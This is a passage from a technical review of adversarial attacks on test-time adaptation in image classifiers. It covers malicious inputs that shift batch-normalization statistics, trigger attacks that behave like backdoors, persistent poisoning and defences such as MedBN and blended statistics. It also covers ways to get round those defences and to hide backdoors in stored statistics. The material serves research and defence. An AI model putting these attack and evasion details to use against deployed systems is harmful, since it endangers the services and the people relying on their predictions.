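The differences between the datasets are harder to explain. Attacks with 20 malicious inputs succeeded far more often on CIFAR-100-C than on CIFAR-10-C, although the pictures are the same size and the networks had the same design. The CIFAR-100-C model also made about three times as many errors without an attack. Its correct answers probably have smaller margins over the other classes, which would fit what happened to the weak pictures in the balanced batches.

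Wu and colleagues suspect that the number of batch-normalization layers also affects the attack's success. With 40 malicious inputs on CIFAR-10-C, the attack on the statistics-only method succeeded in 93% of trials on a network with 28 such layers, 94% on one with 25 and 79% on one with 16. This is weak evidence, because there are only three networks and they also differ in other ways. Wu and colleagues also found that the attack changed the statistics of the later layers most. Burns and Steinhardt found that averages from a single class did the most harm in those same layers.

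In the *indiscriminate* version, the attacker wants to raise the error rate on everyone else's pictures. When 40 of the 200 inputs in a batch were malicious, the statistics-only method's error on the untouched pictures rose from 10.7% to 28.0% on CIFAR-10-C and from 34.5% to 58.4% on CIFAR-100-C. On ImageNet-C, 20 malicious inputs raised it from 47.8% to 79.0%.

Rifat, Ashdown and colleagues (2025) object in *On the Adversarial Vulnerability of Label-Free Test-Time Adaptation* that this attacker needs the correct labels for the other users' pictures. An insider could steal the pictures but not the labels, because the service doesn't have them. When the researchers gave the attacker the model's own predictions instead, the attack raised error on CIFAR-10-C from 20.0% to only 21.0%, compared with 34.1% when it used true labels. The objection doesn't apply to the targeted version, in which the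 attacker needs only the chosen picture and the chosen wrong label.

They then developed an attack that works without labels. It did better than the original against the same statistics-only method. Error rose to about 25% with 10 malicious inputs in 200, 31% with 20, 39% with 40 and 50% with 80. The effect was smaller on ImageNet-C, where 40 malicious inputs raised error from 43.8% to 51.1%.

The attacker in these tests still sees the whole batch and has the current weights. Rifat and colleagues also tested an attacker who has only the original model, from before adaptation. Against TENT, a popular method that uses batch statistics and also retrains the affine parameters, this attacker raised the error on CIFAR-10-C to 36.0%, compared with 38.0% for one who knew the current weights.

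A trigger makes the attack more selective. *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-Time Adaptation* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) describes an attacker who wants every picture with the trigger to receive a chosen label, whatever its true class, while other pictures get roughly their usual predictions. A backdoor behaves the same way, but this attack doesn't involve tampering with the training data or the checkpoint. The attacker needs the original model, which may be a public download, but not the adapted weights, the adaptation method or anyone else's pictures. The attacker must separately get the trigger into the victims' pictures, for instance by putting a patch on an object that their cameras capture.

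The paper tests five adaptation methods with two kinds of trigger. The attack success rate was 79–96% on CIFAR-10-C, 67–93% on CIFAR-100-C and 88–97% on ImageNet-C, compared with less than 4% without an attack. The paper's introduction summarizes these results as around 90%.

All of them require the attacker to supply half of each batch. When the attacker's share varied at random between 10% and 50%, average success fell to about 60%, and when most of the shares were close to 10%, it fell to about 38%. The limit on the downward shift, which is −0.33 for a share of 10% and −1 for a half, may partly explain this. On CIFAR-10-C, success rates were also well below those in the main experiments when the network had 50 layers instead of 32, at 37–76%.

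Nguyen and Nguyen trace the effect to the shared mean and variance, and the attack works only when the attacker's and victim's inputs are in the same batch. The hidden behaviour is therefore not stored in the model the developer released. Testing that model on pictures with the trigger would reveal nothing unusual, as the rates without an attack show.

### Damage that outlasts the batch

Malicious inputs can also damage whatever an adaptation method carries forward to later batches, either a running average or updated weights.

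Cong, He and colleagues (2023) studied this kind of damage in *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models*. Their attacker knows which adaptation method the service uses and has pictures that resemble the model's training data. The attacker can't see the model's weights, architecture or answers, and doesn't control when the malicious inputs arrive among those of other users. The researchers tested networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, measuring accuracy on 1,000 separate pictures after feeding in the malicious inputs, so the figures measure the lasting effect on the model.

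One of the four methods Cong and colleagues attacked, DUA, changes only the running statistics. It updates them after every picture, with a weight that falls as more pictures arrive. In their experiments the weight starts at about 0.1 and settles at 0.005, so the first pictures after deployment count roughly twenty times as much as later ones. Once the weight has settled, a picture's influence halves after about 140 more pictures. Cong and colleagues stress that a disturbance therefore persists into later predictions. They also consider DUA easier to attack than the other methods, because the attacker doesn't even need a substitute copy of the model. However, DUA doesn't change the trained weights, so restoring the statistics the model shipped with undoes all the damage.

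TENT discards each batch's statistics after use but keeps the changes to γ and β, which it adjusts by gradient descent to make the model's predictions more confident. As Cong and colleagues describe it, the values learned from one batch are first used on the next, so a malicious input affects its own batch through the statistics and later batches through γ and β. Wu and colleagues assume that the new values already apply to the current batch, in which case the input affects its own batch in both ways. Refitting the statistics doesn't remove the cause of the later errors, because it leaves γ and β unchanged.

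In the headline result of Cong and colleagues, 10 malicious inputs reduced a model's accuracy from 76.20% to 41.83%. The test used TTT, which retrains much of the network on every incoming picture, and the networks used group normalization. The inputs therefore shared no mean or variance, and the whole loss came from changed weights rather than normalization statistics. The order of arrival also seems to matter, because accuracy fell by only 6.13 points when malicious inputs made up a tenth of a mixed stream.

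An attacker may be able to do harm without altering any pictures, just by choosing which ones to send. Hoang, Vo and Do (2024), in *R.I.P*, describe an attacker who does this with some labelled pictures and sees only the model's answers. The attacker tries to cause *collapse*, in which the model stops predicting one or more classes altogether. In their simulation of a simple two-class model over 120 updates, nearly all predictions converged on a single label, and slower updating reduced the damage. They warn that ordinary users could cause a collapse by accident, and the only remedy they see is to reset every parameter to its original value.

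Rifat and colleagues argue that lasting attacks are not a threat if the operator resets the model often or the attacker can reach only occasional batches. Resets don't help against an attack on the current batch's statistics, because that attack makes no lasting change to the model.

### Do the attacks assume too much?

In *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, Su, Li and colleagues (2024) argue that the earlier attacks make the danger look greater than it is. They say a realistic attacker knows the original model but not its current weights, sees only the model's predictions on the attacker's own inputs, and has to act while other people are using the service.

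They modified the attack of Wu and colleagues to follow these rules and tested it on seven adaptation methods. On CIFAR-10-C, it raised TENT's error from 19.7% to 26.0% and the error of each of the other six methods by less than 1.5 points. This supports the objection, since most of the original attack's strength depended on information that an outsider wouldn't have.

Su and colleagues then designed stronger attacks under the same rules. The table shows four of the methods' error rates on other users' pictures under the most damaging attack they tried.

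| Adaptation method | CIFAR-10-C, no attack | CIFAR-10-C, worst attack | ImageNet-C, no attack | ImageNet-C, worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TENT | 19.7% | 73.9% | 63.5% | 78.0% |
| SAR | 18.9% | 26.8% | 61.3% | 72.6% |
| CoTTA | 16.5% | 18.3% | 63.0% | 68.8% |
| ROID | 16.4% | 19.1% | 53.4% | 59.9% |

They conclude that adaptation methods are more robust than people had believed, especially those that average their weights over time, such as CoTTA and ROID. This is clearly right on CIFAR-10-C but less clear on ImageNet-C, where both methods lost about 6 points, and CoTTA lost about 10 when the attacks came in concentrated bursts.

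A model that doesn't adapt at all has an error rate of 43.8% on CIFAR-10-C and 82.1% on ImageNet-C. Under attack, TENT did much worse than this on CIFAR-10-C, but in every other case in the table, the attacked model still made fewer errors than the unadapted one. For an operator whose pictures really are this badly corrupted, giving up adaptation could cause more errors than the attacks do.

Su and colleagues also tested defences on a method that, like TENT, trains the model to make more confident predictions. They excluded images with uncertain predictions from training, trained on randomly altered copies of the rest, and averaged the model's weights over time. Error under their two strongest attacks fell from 54.1% and 73.9% to about 20%, almost the level without an attack. All three defences limit the weight updates but not the use of batch statistics, which suggests that most of the damage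 in these experiments came through the weights.

Randomly altering images may hinder one attacker but help another. Su and colleagues found it to be among the most effective protections. In a simulation by Hoang and colleagues, it was one of two conditions for the model to collapse, and without it the model shifted but didn't collapse completely. Both results may be right, because random alterations can disrupt changes that an attacker has calculated precisely, but they also multiply the influence of an ordinary image that the model has misread. An operator who tests only against images an attacker has altered could miss the second problem.

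Weight averaging has limits too. It cut the trigger attack's success rate to about 13%, but Nguyen and Nguyen raised it to about 41% with a simple modification.

Part of the dispute is about what should count as harm. Su and colleagues consider it misleading to score an attack by its effect on the batch it was designed for, because such inputs may disturb only that batch's statistics and not the adaptation itself. That is a good reason to measure the two effects separately, but the effect on the attacked batch still matters. Mislabelling one road sign can harm a driver even if predictions on the next batch are normal.

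The later attacks also assume a lot, though not the same things.

| Attack | Reads other users' inputs | Knowledge of the model | Attacker's share of the inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | yes | current weights | 2.5–20% in the main tests |
| Cong and colleagues | no | adaptation method, and data like the training data | 10 inputs, or 10% of the stream |
| Su and colleagues | no | original weights | half |
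| Rifat and colleagues | yes | current or original weights | 5–40% |
| Nguyen and Nguyen | no | original weights | half, or 10–50% |

The share given for Su and colleagues comes from Nguyen and Nguyen, who say they copied it. Nguyen and Nguyen also list Rifat and colleagues' attack as needing no access to users' data, but its published procedure takes the whole batch as input.

In attacks that affect the current batch, an attacker who can read the other inputs needs to control only a few per cent of the batch, but has to see those inputs and respond before the service processes them. An attacker who can't read them gets high success rates only by controlling about half the batch, which on a busy service means sending as many pictures as all the other users combined. In no experiment here did an attacker reach a success rate near 90% with a small share of the batch and no view of the other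 inputs.

It is easier to defend the assumption that attackers have the original model, since many services start from a public checkpoint. Hiding the adapted weights seems to add little protection. When Su and colleagues tested two attacks on TENT, attackers did about as well without the current weights as with them. Error rates were 73.6% with the weights and 73.9% without them for one attack, and 56.8% and 54.1% for the other. A private starting model would be a bigger obstacle, though Cong and colleagues show that lasting damage is still possible.

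All the momentary attacks depend on the attacker's inputs sharing a batch with the victim's. Wu and colleagues exclude methods that adapt to one input at a time, because those make a separate prediction for each input. Cong and colleagues give driving and medical diagnosis as uses of test-time adaptation, but these may not involve a service with many anonymous users. If a car adapts only to images from its own camera, an attacker has to change what the camera records. None of these papers reports an attack on a working service, so it remains unknown how often outsiders could get their inputs into the same batch as a victim's.

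An operator can stop one user's inputs from affecting another's predictions by giving each user separate batches, but these may be very small, which can raise the error rate by more than some of these attacks do. The operator can instead keep the shared batches and compute the statistics in a way that a few extreme inputs can't easily shift.

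## Which ways of computing the statistics resist malicious inputs?

Stored statistics resist malicious inputs completely because the batch doesn't affect them, but they also can't adapt to a real change in the data. Wu and colleagues found that adaptation raised accuracy on moderately corrupted images by more than 5 points on CIFAR-10-C, 10 on CIFAR-100-C and 12 on ImageNet-C. When the same methods kept the training-time statistics and updated only the affine parameters, the gain disappeared and accuracy dropped sharply.

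An attack and a change in the weather both shift the activations that the normalization layer receives, so a defence that reduces the effect of one tends to reduce the effect of the other. But fog usually affects every image in the batch, while an attacker may control only a few.

### Blending batch and stored statistics

Wu and colleagues' first defence takes a weighted average of the two kinds of statistics:

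mean used = τ × stored mean + (1 − τ) × batch mean

variance used = τ × stored variance + (1 − τ) × batch variance

With τ = 0 the layer uses only the batch, and with τ = 1 only the stored values. (One sentence in the paper swaps the two ends, but its formula and results fit this version.)

Blending multiplies each input's effect on the mean by 1 − τ. In the earlier example, an attacker shifts 10 of 200 pictures by ten standard deviations. If the stored statistics are right for the other 190 and τ = 0.6, the mean moves by 0.2 instead of 0.5, and the variance rises to 2.9 instead of 5.75. Both changes still grow without limit as the attacker's shift grows.

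The second defence uses only stored statistics in the last few layers, where the attack changes the batch statistics most. The change is largest in the 52nd of the network's 53 normalization layers.

On ImageNet-C with 20 malicious inputs out of 200, the two defences together roughly halved the targeted attack's success rate from 100%. Most of the reduction came from using stored statistics in the last eight layers, which lowered the success rate by about 40 points when τ was already 0.6. With 40 malicious inputs, the two defences together lowered the success rate by only about 20 points.

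Accuracy on corrupted pictures was highest near τ = 0.5, about 2 points above pure batch statistics, and fell steeply only above 0.7. Using stored statistics in up to 16 late layers lowered accuracy by only about 2 points. However, Wu and colleagues point out that an operator has to choose τ and the number of layers without knowing what the new data will look like.

### Replacing the mean with the median

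In *MedBN*, Park, Hwang and colleagues (2024) normalize each channel with the median of its activations in the batch instead of their mean. They prove that a single malicious value can move the mean any distance, whereas the median stays within the range of the benign values if the attacker controls less than half of all the values.

The median resists extreme values better than the mean. Suppose a channel's activations follow a normal distribution and an attacker pushes 5% of them far above the rest. The half of the values below the median then all come from the unaltered 95%, so the median lies above 0.5/0.95, or 52.6%, of the unaltered values. That is 0.07 standard deviations above their centre. The median stays there whether the push is ten standard deviations or a hundred, while the mean moves by 0.5 standard deviations in the first case and 5 in the second.

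The median becomes less resistant as the attacker's share of the values grows. It moves by 0.14 standard deviations when the attacker controls 10% of the values, 0.32 at 20% and 0.97 at 40%. Once the attacker controls half, there is no limit on how far they can move it.

MedBN's variance has no such protection. It is the average squared distance from the median, which works out as

MedBN variance = batch variance + (batch mean − batch median)²

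The variance computed around the median can never be smaller than the ordinary batch variance, and a single extreme value can make it arbitrarily large. Park and colleagues' theorem covers only the estimate of the centre, not the spread. They also tested a version that estimates both robustly, replacing the standard deviation with the *median absolute deviation*, the median distance from the median.

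The table below shows how each choice treats the example of 10 shifted pictures in 200. The last row multiplies the median absolute deviation by 1.48 so that it equals the standard deviation for normally distributed data.

| Statistics | Centre | Spread | Innocent activation of 0 becomes | Innocent activation of 1 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stored, if correct | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| batch mean and variance | 0.5 | 2.40 | −0.21 | 0.21 |
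| blend with τ = 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.70 | −0.12 | 0.47 |
| MedBN | 0.07 | 2.44 | −0.03 | 0.38 |
| median and rescaled median absolute deviation | 0.07 | 1.06 | −0.06 | 0.88 |

MedBN removes most of the displacement but leaves the gap between the two benign activations at 0.41, about the same as with ordinary batch statistics. An attacker could therefore still erase most of the information in a single channel. Park and colleagues found that in the deep layers of a real network, malicious inputs disturbed MedBN's variances less than those of ordinary batch normalization, presumably because the earlier layers passed on a less distorted signal.

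### How the defences compared in the same tests

Park and colleagues tested several defences against Wu and colleagues' targeted attack, using heavily corrupted images. The attacker knew the model, the defence and the whole batch, and controlled 40 of 200 inputs on the CIFAR datasets and 20 of 200 on ImageNet-C. The table gives the attack success rates.

| Statistics | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
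|---|---|---|---|
| batch mean and variance | 83.9% | 91.8% | 97.8% |
| Wu and colleagues' blend | 33.9% | 16.6% | 32.2% |
| moving average over batches | 18.2% | 8.7% | 11.0% |
| MedBN | 19.2% | 2.8% | 0.4% |
| MedBN and the blend together | 8.8% | 2.0% | 1.1% |
| median and median absolute deviation | 2.9% | 0.1% | 0.3% |

When no inputs are malicious, MedBN has a slightly higher error rate than ordinary batch statistics. The error rate rose from 14.9% to 15.2% on CIFAR-10-C, from 40.1% to 40.8% on CIFAR-100-C and from 66.6% to 69.6% on ImageNet-C. Some increase is expected because MedBN uses medians but the network was trained with means, and the two differ wherever a channel's activations are skewed.

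The median absolute deviation reduces accuracy far more. On ImageNet-C without an attack, it raised the error to 85.1%, which is worse than the 81.5% that ordinary batch statistics gave under an attack meant to cause as many errors as possible. Part of this increase may be avoidable, because the published formula lacks the factor of 1.48 and so would make every activation about one and a half times too large on normally distributed data. Park and colleagues don't report a rescaled version.

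MedBN's exposed variance does seem to matter for targeted attacks. Replacing it cut their success rate on CIFAR-10-C from 19.2% to 2.9%. It mattered less for an attack meant only to cause errors, which added 16.1 percentage points to the error on CIFAR-10-C with ordinary batch statistics, 7.2 with MedBN and 5.1 with the median absolute deviation.

The targeted attack succeeded more often when the attacker controlled a larger share of the inputs, as the arithmetic predicts. On CIFAR-10-C, it succeeded against MedBN in 7% of trials with 10 malicious inputs, 19% with 40 and 38% with 80. On CIFAR-100-C, it succeeded in only 4% even with 80, perhaps partly because a network making errors is less likely to output the attacker's chosen label by chance when there are a hundred labels instead of ten.

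The moving average in the table starts from the stored statistics and gives each new batch a weight of 0.2. In these tests, a single attacked batch followed a run of clean ones, which is the easiest case for a moving average. If every batch contained malicious inputs, attacked batches would make up 67% of the average after five batches and 89% after ten. The small weight on each new batch also makes the average slow to adapt to a genuine change.

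The blend did worst on the corruption where adaptation helps most. Under the attack meant to cause errors on CIFAR-10-C, it had a lower error rate than pure batch statistics for defocus blur (16.8% against 23.9%) but a higher one for impulse noise (50.6% against 45.6%). Guha Majumdar and Saha had found a very large gain from batch statistics on impulse noise, so a defence that keeps part of the stored values can lose a lot of that gain.

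The median avoids some of this conflict because it shifts when the whole batch changes. It works less well for mixed batches. If a fifth of the pictures come from a new camera, they have little effect on the median, just like an attacker's pictures.

### Stein shrinkage

A classical result in statistics concerns estimating three or more means at once from noisy, normally distributed data. Multiplying all the sample means by a suitable factor, which pulls them towards zero, gives a smaller total squared error on average than using them as they are. A normalization layer estimates one mean per channel, so Ivolgina, Fletcher and Vemuri (2025), in *Admissibility of Stein Shrinkage for Batch Normalization*, apply the same correction:

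means used = (1 − (C − 2)s²/‖μ‖²) × μ

Here μ is the list of batch means for the C channels, ‖μ‖² is the sum of their squares, and s² is their estimated variance. The variances get a different correction:

variance used = n/(n + 1) × batch variance + k × V

where n is the number of activations per channel, V is the geometric mean of all the channels' variances, and k is a small constant.

Shrinking a mean towards zero blends it with zero instead of with its stored value, which could weaken an attacker's influence. The size of this effect depends on s². In the classical estimator, s² is the sampling error of each mean, which is usually too small to change the means much when a batch has thousands of activations per channel. Ivolgina and colleagues describe s² as the variance of the vector of means, which could also refer to the spread across channels. If so, the shrinkage could be strong at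 any batch size.

The variance correction is tiny for most channels. With 1,568 activations per channel and 64 channels, k can be at most about 0.0025. If an attacker inflates one channel's variance from 1 to 5.75 while V stays near 1, the corrected value is still about 5.75. The correction matters only in channels whose variance is close to zero, where dividing by the variance would greatly amplify noise.

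The theory doesn't fit an attack through the batch because it assumes that the attacker's changes average out to zero, while such an attack succeeds by pushing the statistics in a chosen direction. The proof for the means also uses Jensen's inequality in the wrong direction. It treats the average of a reciprocal as no larger than the reciprocal of the average, when it is always at least as large.

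Shrinkage produced large gains in accuracy under noise and adversarial attack. On CIFAR-10 with batches of 32, random noise at the lowest level tested reduced accuracy to 29.8% with ordinary batch normalization and 60.7% with shrinkage. Correcting only the means gave 56.8%, so most of the gain came from them. When a one-step adversarial attack altered the pictures, accuracy was 0.3% with ordinary batch normalization and 42.7% with shrinkage. Under an iterative attack, the figures were 0.1% and 27.5%. Shrinkage had little effect on accuracy for clean pictures, raising it by 1.7 points with batches of 32 and lowering it by 0.9 points with batches of 64.

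In all these tests, the noise or the attack altered the pictures the network was classifying. Ivolgina and colleagues don't report whether shrinkage protects an unaltered picture from malicious inputs in the same batch. Repeating Wu and colleagues' attack on a network with shrinkage would test this directly.

### What the 2026 trigger attack tested

Nguyen and Nguyen describe their attack, which makes a model give a chosen label to pictures containing a trigger, as strongly robust against existing defences. Of the defences in this section, they tested it only against MedBN, and not against blended statistics, stored statistics in the late layers or Stein shrinkage.

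The tests also covered two kinds of defence besides MedBN and weight averaging. Filters that discard uncertain inputs failed because the malicious inputs produced more confident predictions than ordinary inputs did. A method that tries to remove the trigger from each picture reduced the attack's success rate from 79–93% to 51–66%.

In Nguyen and Nguyen's tests on CIFAR-10-C, MedBN lowered the attack's average success rate from 88% to 78% across five adaptation methods and two triggers. MedBN was much more effective in Park and colleagues' tests, but the attacker in Nguyen and Nguyen's tests supplied half of each batch. The result doesn't contradict Park and colleagues' guarantee, which requires the attacker to control less than half. Nguyen and Nguyen don't report how MedBN performs when the attacker supplies a smaller share of the batch.

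A more serious doubt about the earlier results is that MedBN may have looked strong partly because the attacks against it were poorly optimized. An attacker normally improves malicious inputs by following gradients, which show how a small change to each input would affect the outcome. A small change to an input far from the median doesn't move the median, so the gradient gives the attacker no guidance. Nguyen and Nguyen avoided this problem by calculating their inputs on a network with ordinary batch normalization and then using them against MedBN.

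This explanation is plausible but can only be partly right, because MedBN's variance still responds to every input and so still provides a gradient. Park and colleagues tried to get around the median with an attack that kept the malicious inputs' median close to that of the innocent ones. It succeeded in only 7.5% of trials, compared with 18.4% for the standard attack, so it is weak evidence of how MedBN would perform in the worst case. A better test would calculate 40 malicious inputs out of 200 against ordinary batch normalization and then run them against MedBN.

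A robust average alone can't protect against an attacker who controls half the batch. If 100 activations cluster around 0 and 100 around 10, the activations themselves don't show which cluster is the attacker's. The layer needs information from outside the batch, and the stored statistics provide some. Blending them with the batch statistics is therefore a natural defence to try against Nguyen and Nguyen's attack, although with τ = 0.6 an attacker controlling half the batch could still move the mean by a fifth of the distance between the clusters.

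## Could a hidden behaviour be planted through the statistics?

Planting a hidden behaviour through the statistics looks possible if the weights have been trained to support it, but no published experiment seems to have tested this with a backdoor. The closest evidence comes from robustness research. In *Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a network that behaves in two ways depending only on which of two sets of statistics it uses.

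In this section the attacker supplies the checkpoint or the data for a refit, rather than sending inputs to a running model as in the last two sections. Someone who can edit a checkpoint's statistics can usually edit its weights too, and Qi and colleagues point out that batch normalization in evaluation mode doesn't enlarge the class of functions a network can compute. The statistics could still interest an attacker because people who check a model may compare only its parameters, and because owners often refit the statistics without suspecting that this could matter.

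### Three claims that need different experiments

The idea that statistics can change a model's behaviour covers three separate claims. *Degradation* means new statistics make the model worse. *Selection* means the weights support two behaviours and the statistics determine which one appears. *Delayed release* means the shipped statistics suppress a behaviour that appears after a refit. Each claim needs its own comparison between models with identical trained weights, including the affine parameters.

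| Claim | What to compare | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Degradation | old and new statistics | accuracy falls |
| Selection | two sets of statistics | the model works under both sets but does different things |
| Delayed release | shipped statistics and an owner's ordinary refit | a behaviour that was absent before the refit appears after it |

There is plenty of evidence that changing the statistics can degrade a model. Saffarini cut a classifier's accuracy from about 90% to 3.5% by replacing its statistics. Shen and Li (2026), in *Published Unlearning Numbers Move Per Checkpoint*, compared 90 pairs of networks. They trained both networks in each pair the same way, but let only one update its running statistics. Training doesn't use the stored values, so the two networks had identical weights in all 90 pairs, yet their test accuracy differed by between 9.50 and 75.81 points.

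A backdoor would be hard to hide in a model that performs badly, because the owner would soon notice the errors. To show that normalization statistics can select whether a backdoor is active, an experimenter would have to show that accuracy on ordinary pictures is about the same under both sets of statistics, while the attack success rate is low under one and high under the other. The attack success rate alone could mislead, because if bad statistics make a model label every picture "truck", an attack aimed at "truck" always succeeds, even without a backdoor.

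Delayed release is harder to achieve because the new statistics come from whatever pictures the owner uses, which the attacker doesn't choose. The behaviour would have to appear after refits on different samples of ordinary data. Seeing it after fine-tuning can't establish that the new statistics triggered it, because fine-tuning also changes the weights.

### What the statistics can express

In evaluation mode, the layer only multiplies each channel by a gain, a = γ/√(σ² + ε), and adds a shift, c = β − aμ. An editor can set the gain through the stored variance, σ², and then the shift through the stored mean, μ. Suppose a channel has γ = 0.5 and β = 0, and the editor wants a gain of 2 and a shift of 3. Ignoring ε, a stored variance of 0.0625 gives the gain, since 0.5/0.25 = 2, and a stored mean of −1.5 gives the shift. No stored variance would give a gain of −2, because the square root is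 always positive, so the gain keeps the sign of γ.

The constant ε also limits the gain's size to about 316 times γ at PyTorch's default of 0.00001, so a channel with γ = 0 stays off whatever the statistics are. Within these limits, editing a channel's stored mean and variance can have any effect on it that retraining its two affine parameters could.

A ResNet-18 stores a mean and a variance for each of its 4,800 normalized channels, or 9,600 numbers in total. It has more than a thousand times as many trained parameters, about 11.7 million, but each stored number affects a whole channel.

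The same gain and shift apply to every picture, which makes it hard to target particular ones. Suppose all the stored means are 0 in the earlier toy network with cat, dog and truck channels, and someone changes the dog channel's mean to −4. Every picture's dog score rises by 4. An average cat now scores (3, 4, 0) and an average truck (0, 4, 3), so the network calls everything a dog.

A backdoor has to respond to its trigger, and changing the statistics can't add a filter that detects that trigger. In a deep network, however, rescaling existing channels in many layers can produce responses that no single layer had before, because later layers combine the channels of earlier ones and functions such as ReLU make the effect of a shift depend on the picture.

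### How much scales and shifts can do on their own

Frankle, Schwab and Morcos (2020), in *Training BatchNorm and Only BatchNorm*, measured this in an extreme case. They left all of a network's filters and its output layer at their random starting values and trained only the affine parameters. A ResNet-110 trained this way classified 69.5% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, compared with 93.3% when they trained everything and 10% for guessing. They trained only 8,300 of its 1.7 million parameters. An 866-layer network reached 82%.

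The affine parameters' position in the network seems to account for much of this. When Frankle and colleagues trained two randomly chosen weights per channel instead of each channel's scale and shift, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 17 to 21 points lower. Training a few thousand scales and shifts can thus turn random filters into a fair ten-class classifier. A trained network has better filters, and a single hidden response would presumably need less capacity than distinguishing ten classes.

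This is indirect evidence about the statistics, and the comparison fails in two places. First, changing the statistics can't reverse the sign of a gain. All the values of γ started between 0 and 1, but after training a quarter of those in the ResNet-110 were negative. Another 27% were within 0.01 of zero, which effectively switched their channels off, though a very large stored variance can imitate this. Repeating the experiment with every gain forced to stay positive would show how much of the 69.5% depends on reversed signs.

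Edited statistics also differ from measured ones in how much control they allow over each number. Gradient descent adjusted each affine parameter separately to reduce the error on labelled pictures. Someone editing a file can also set each stored number separately, but someone choosing pictures for a refit can't, because all 9,600 numbers in a ResNet-18 come from the same pictures. Changing the pictures to move one number moves the others too.

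A refit also forces each channel's output to have a mean of β and a standard deviation of about |γ| over the pictures used for the refit. Suppose γ = 1, β = 0 and ReLU comes next. An editor could silence the channel for practically every picture by storing a very large mean. A refit couldn't silence the channel for all the pictures used, because outputs that vary around 0 must sometimes be positive. It could silence the channel completely only for other pictures, whose activations are much lower.

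Apart from the reversed signs, the results of Frankle and colleagues are therefore a rough guide to what someone could do by editing the checkpoint, but they are of little use for judging what someone could achieve by supplying data for a refit.

### Networks that keep two sets of statistics

Some networks already use the same filters with two sets of normalization layers. In *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019) trained classifiers on ordinary pictures and on adversarially altered copies, with separate batch normalization for each. In one large network, this added only 0.5% more parameters. They discarded the second set after training because they wanted better accuracy on ordinary pictures.

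In *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, Xie and Yuille (2019) tested both sets in a 152-layer network on ImageNet. With the clean set, the network classified 79.3% of unaltered pictures correctly. With the adversarial set, it classified 38.3% of attacked pictures correctly, compared with 20.9% for a network trained on the same mixture with a single set. The 79.3% and 38.3% scores were each within a point of the score for a network trained only on that kind of picture.

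So the same filters can support two behaviours, and a few normalization numbers can select between them. Xie and Yuille attributed the difference in behaviour to the statistics, but each of their sets also had its own affine parameters, which could equally have caused it.

Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal (2022), in *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training*, distinguished between the two explanations. They trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with one shared set of statistics and two sets of affine parameters, and it was as robust to attack as a network with two sets of each. When the two kinds of picture also shared the affine parameters, robustness fell almost to zero. Networks with layer or group normalization showed the same pattern. Separate affine parameters are therefore enough to produce the two behaviours.

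That leaves open whether separate statistics would also be enough. Zhang and colleagues tried both arrangements with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. They trained and tested against attacks that could change each pixel by up to 8 or 16 on a 0–255 scale. The table gives accuracy on unaltered pictures and under a ten-step attack.

| Separate for the two kinds of picture | Set in use | Unaltered (8 steps) | Attacked (8 steps) | Unaltered (16 steps) | Attacked (16 steps) |
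|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| statistics and affine parameters | clean | 94.9% | 0.3% | 94.2% | 0.0% |
| statistics and affine parameters | adversarial | 82.8% | 51.3% | 61.8% | 31.7% |
| affine parameters only | clean | 94.7% | 0.1% | 94.3% | 0.0% |
| affine parameters only | adversarial | 81.9% | 51.0% | 60.0% | 30.9% |
| statistics only | clean | 89.2% | 49.5% | 86.4% | 1.1% |
| statistics only | adversarial | 85.5% | 49.4% | 55.9% | 21.9% |

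The last two rows show the effect of the statistics alone. In the 16-step network, replacing the clean statistics with the adversarial ones lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures by 30 points and raised it on attacked pictures by 21. The swap therefore selected which task the network did better, and didn't just degrade it. However, the robustness was partly superficial, since accuracy fell from 21.9% to 10.6% under a stronger attack.

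The 8-step network was about equally robust with either set of statistics, possibly because the alterations were small enough for a single compromise to work on both kinds of picture. Training then did not have to produce two different behaviours.

Zhang and colleagues fairly conclude from the table that the statistics matter less than the affine parameters. But an attacker would need only one method that works, and at 16 steps the statistics worked on their own. Training had prepared the weights for this by using each set of statistics with its own kind of picture. Robustness is also a general property of the network, unlike a backdoor, which is a response to one particular pattern.

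Zhang and colleagues also mixed parts of the network that had separate statistics and affine parameters for clean and adversarial pictures. With the adversarial affine parameters in place, switching to the clean set's statistics reduced accuracy under the 8-step attack from 51.3% to 17.1%. They then measured new statistics on unaltered pictures while keeping the adversarial affine parameters, and accuracy returned to 51.8%. The drop had come from combining statistics with affine parameters they didn't fit, and the kind of picture used to measure the statistics made almost no difference.

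With the clean affine parameters, accuracy under attack stayed below 0.5% whichever of these statistics the network used. None of them could produce a behaviour that the trained parameters didn't support.

The 16-step network with shared affine parameters should respond differently to a refit, because its two sets of statistics differ only in the pictures that produced them. If someone shipped it with the adversarial statistics and the owner refitted them on ordinary pictures, accuracy on ordinary pictures should rise from about 56% to about 86%, while accuracy under attack should fall from about 22% to about 1%. The owner would probably notice the improvement and miss the loss of robustness. This would be similar to delayed release but harmless, although a model that starts at 56% would not pass for a normal one.

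### Has anyone isolated the statistics in a backdoor?

In *Unlearn to Relearn Backdoors*, Shin and Park (2024) report backdoors that stay inactive until a routine update. On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate was below 1% before fine-tuning and up to 94% after it. The fine-tuning also changed the weights, and their tables include no test that refreshed only the statistics, so we can't tell whether that would have been enough to activate the backdoors.

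A defence against backdoors is more relevant to this question, but it changes both the normalization statistics and the affine parameters. Kadir, Addluri and Sonntag (2024), in *Revealing Vulnerabilities of Neural Networks in Parameter Learning*, studied backdoors that change a model's answer, the heat map meant to explain it, or both. At test time, they replaced each batch-normalization layer with one that uses batch statistics and has no affine parameters. This cut the attack success rate by about 99%.

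Kadir and colleagues may be right to blame the affine parameters, but the replacement also removed the stored statistics. Replacing only the statistics would have separated their effects. They also found that attackers could plant the same backdoors in networks without batch normalization, so a backdoor doesn't need these layers. The trigger attack on test-time adaptation does work through the statistics, but only while the attacker's inputs are in the batch.

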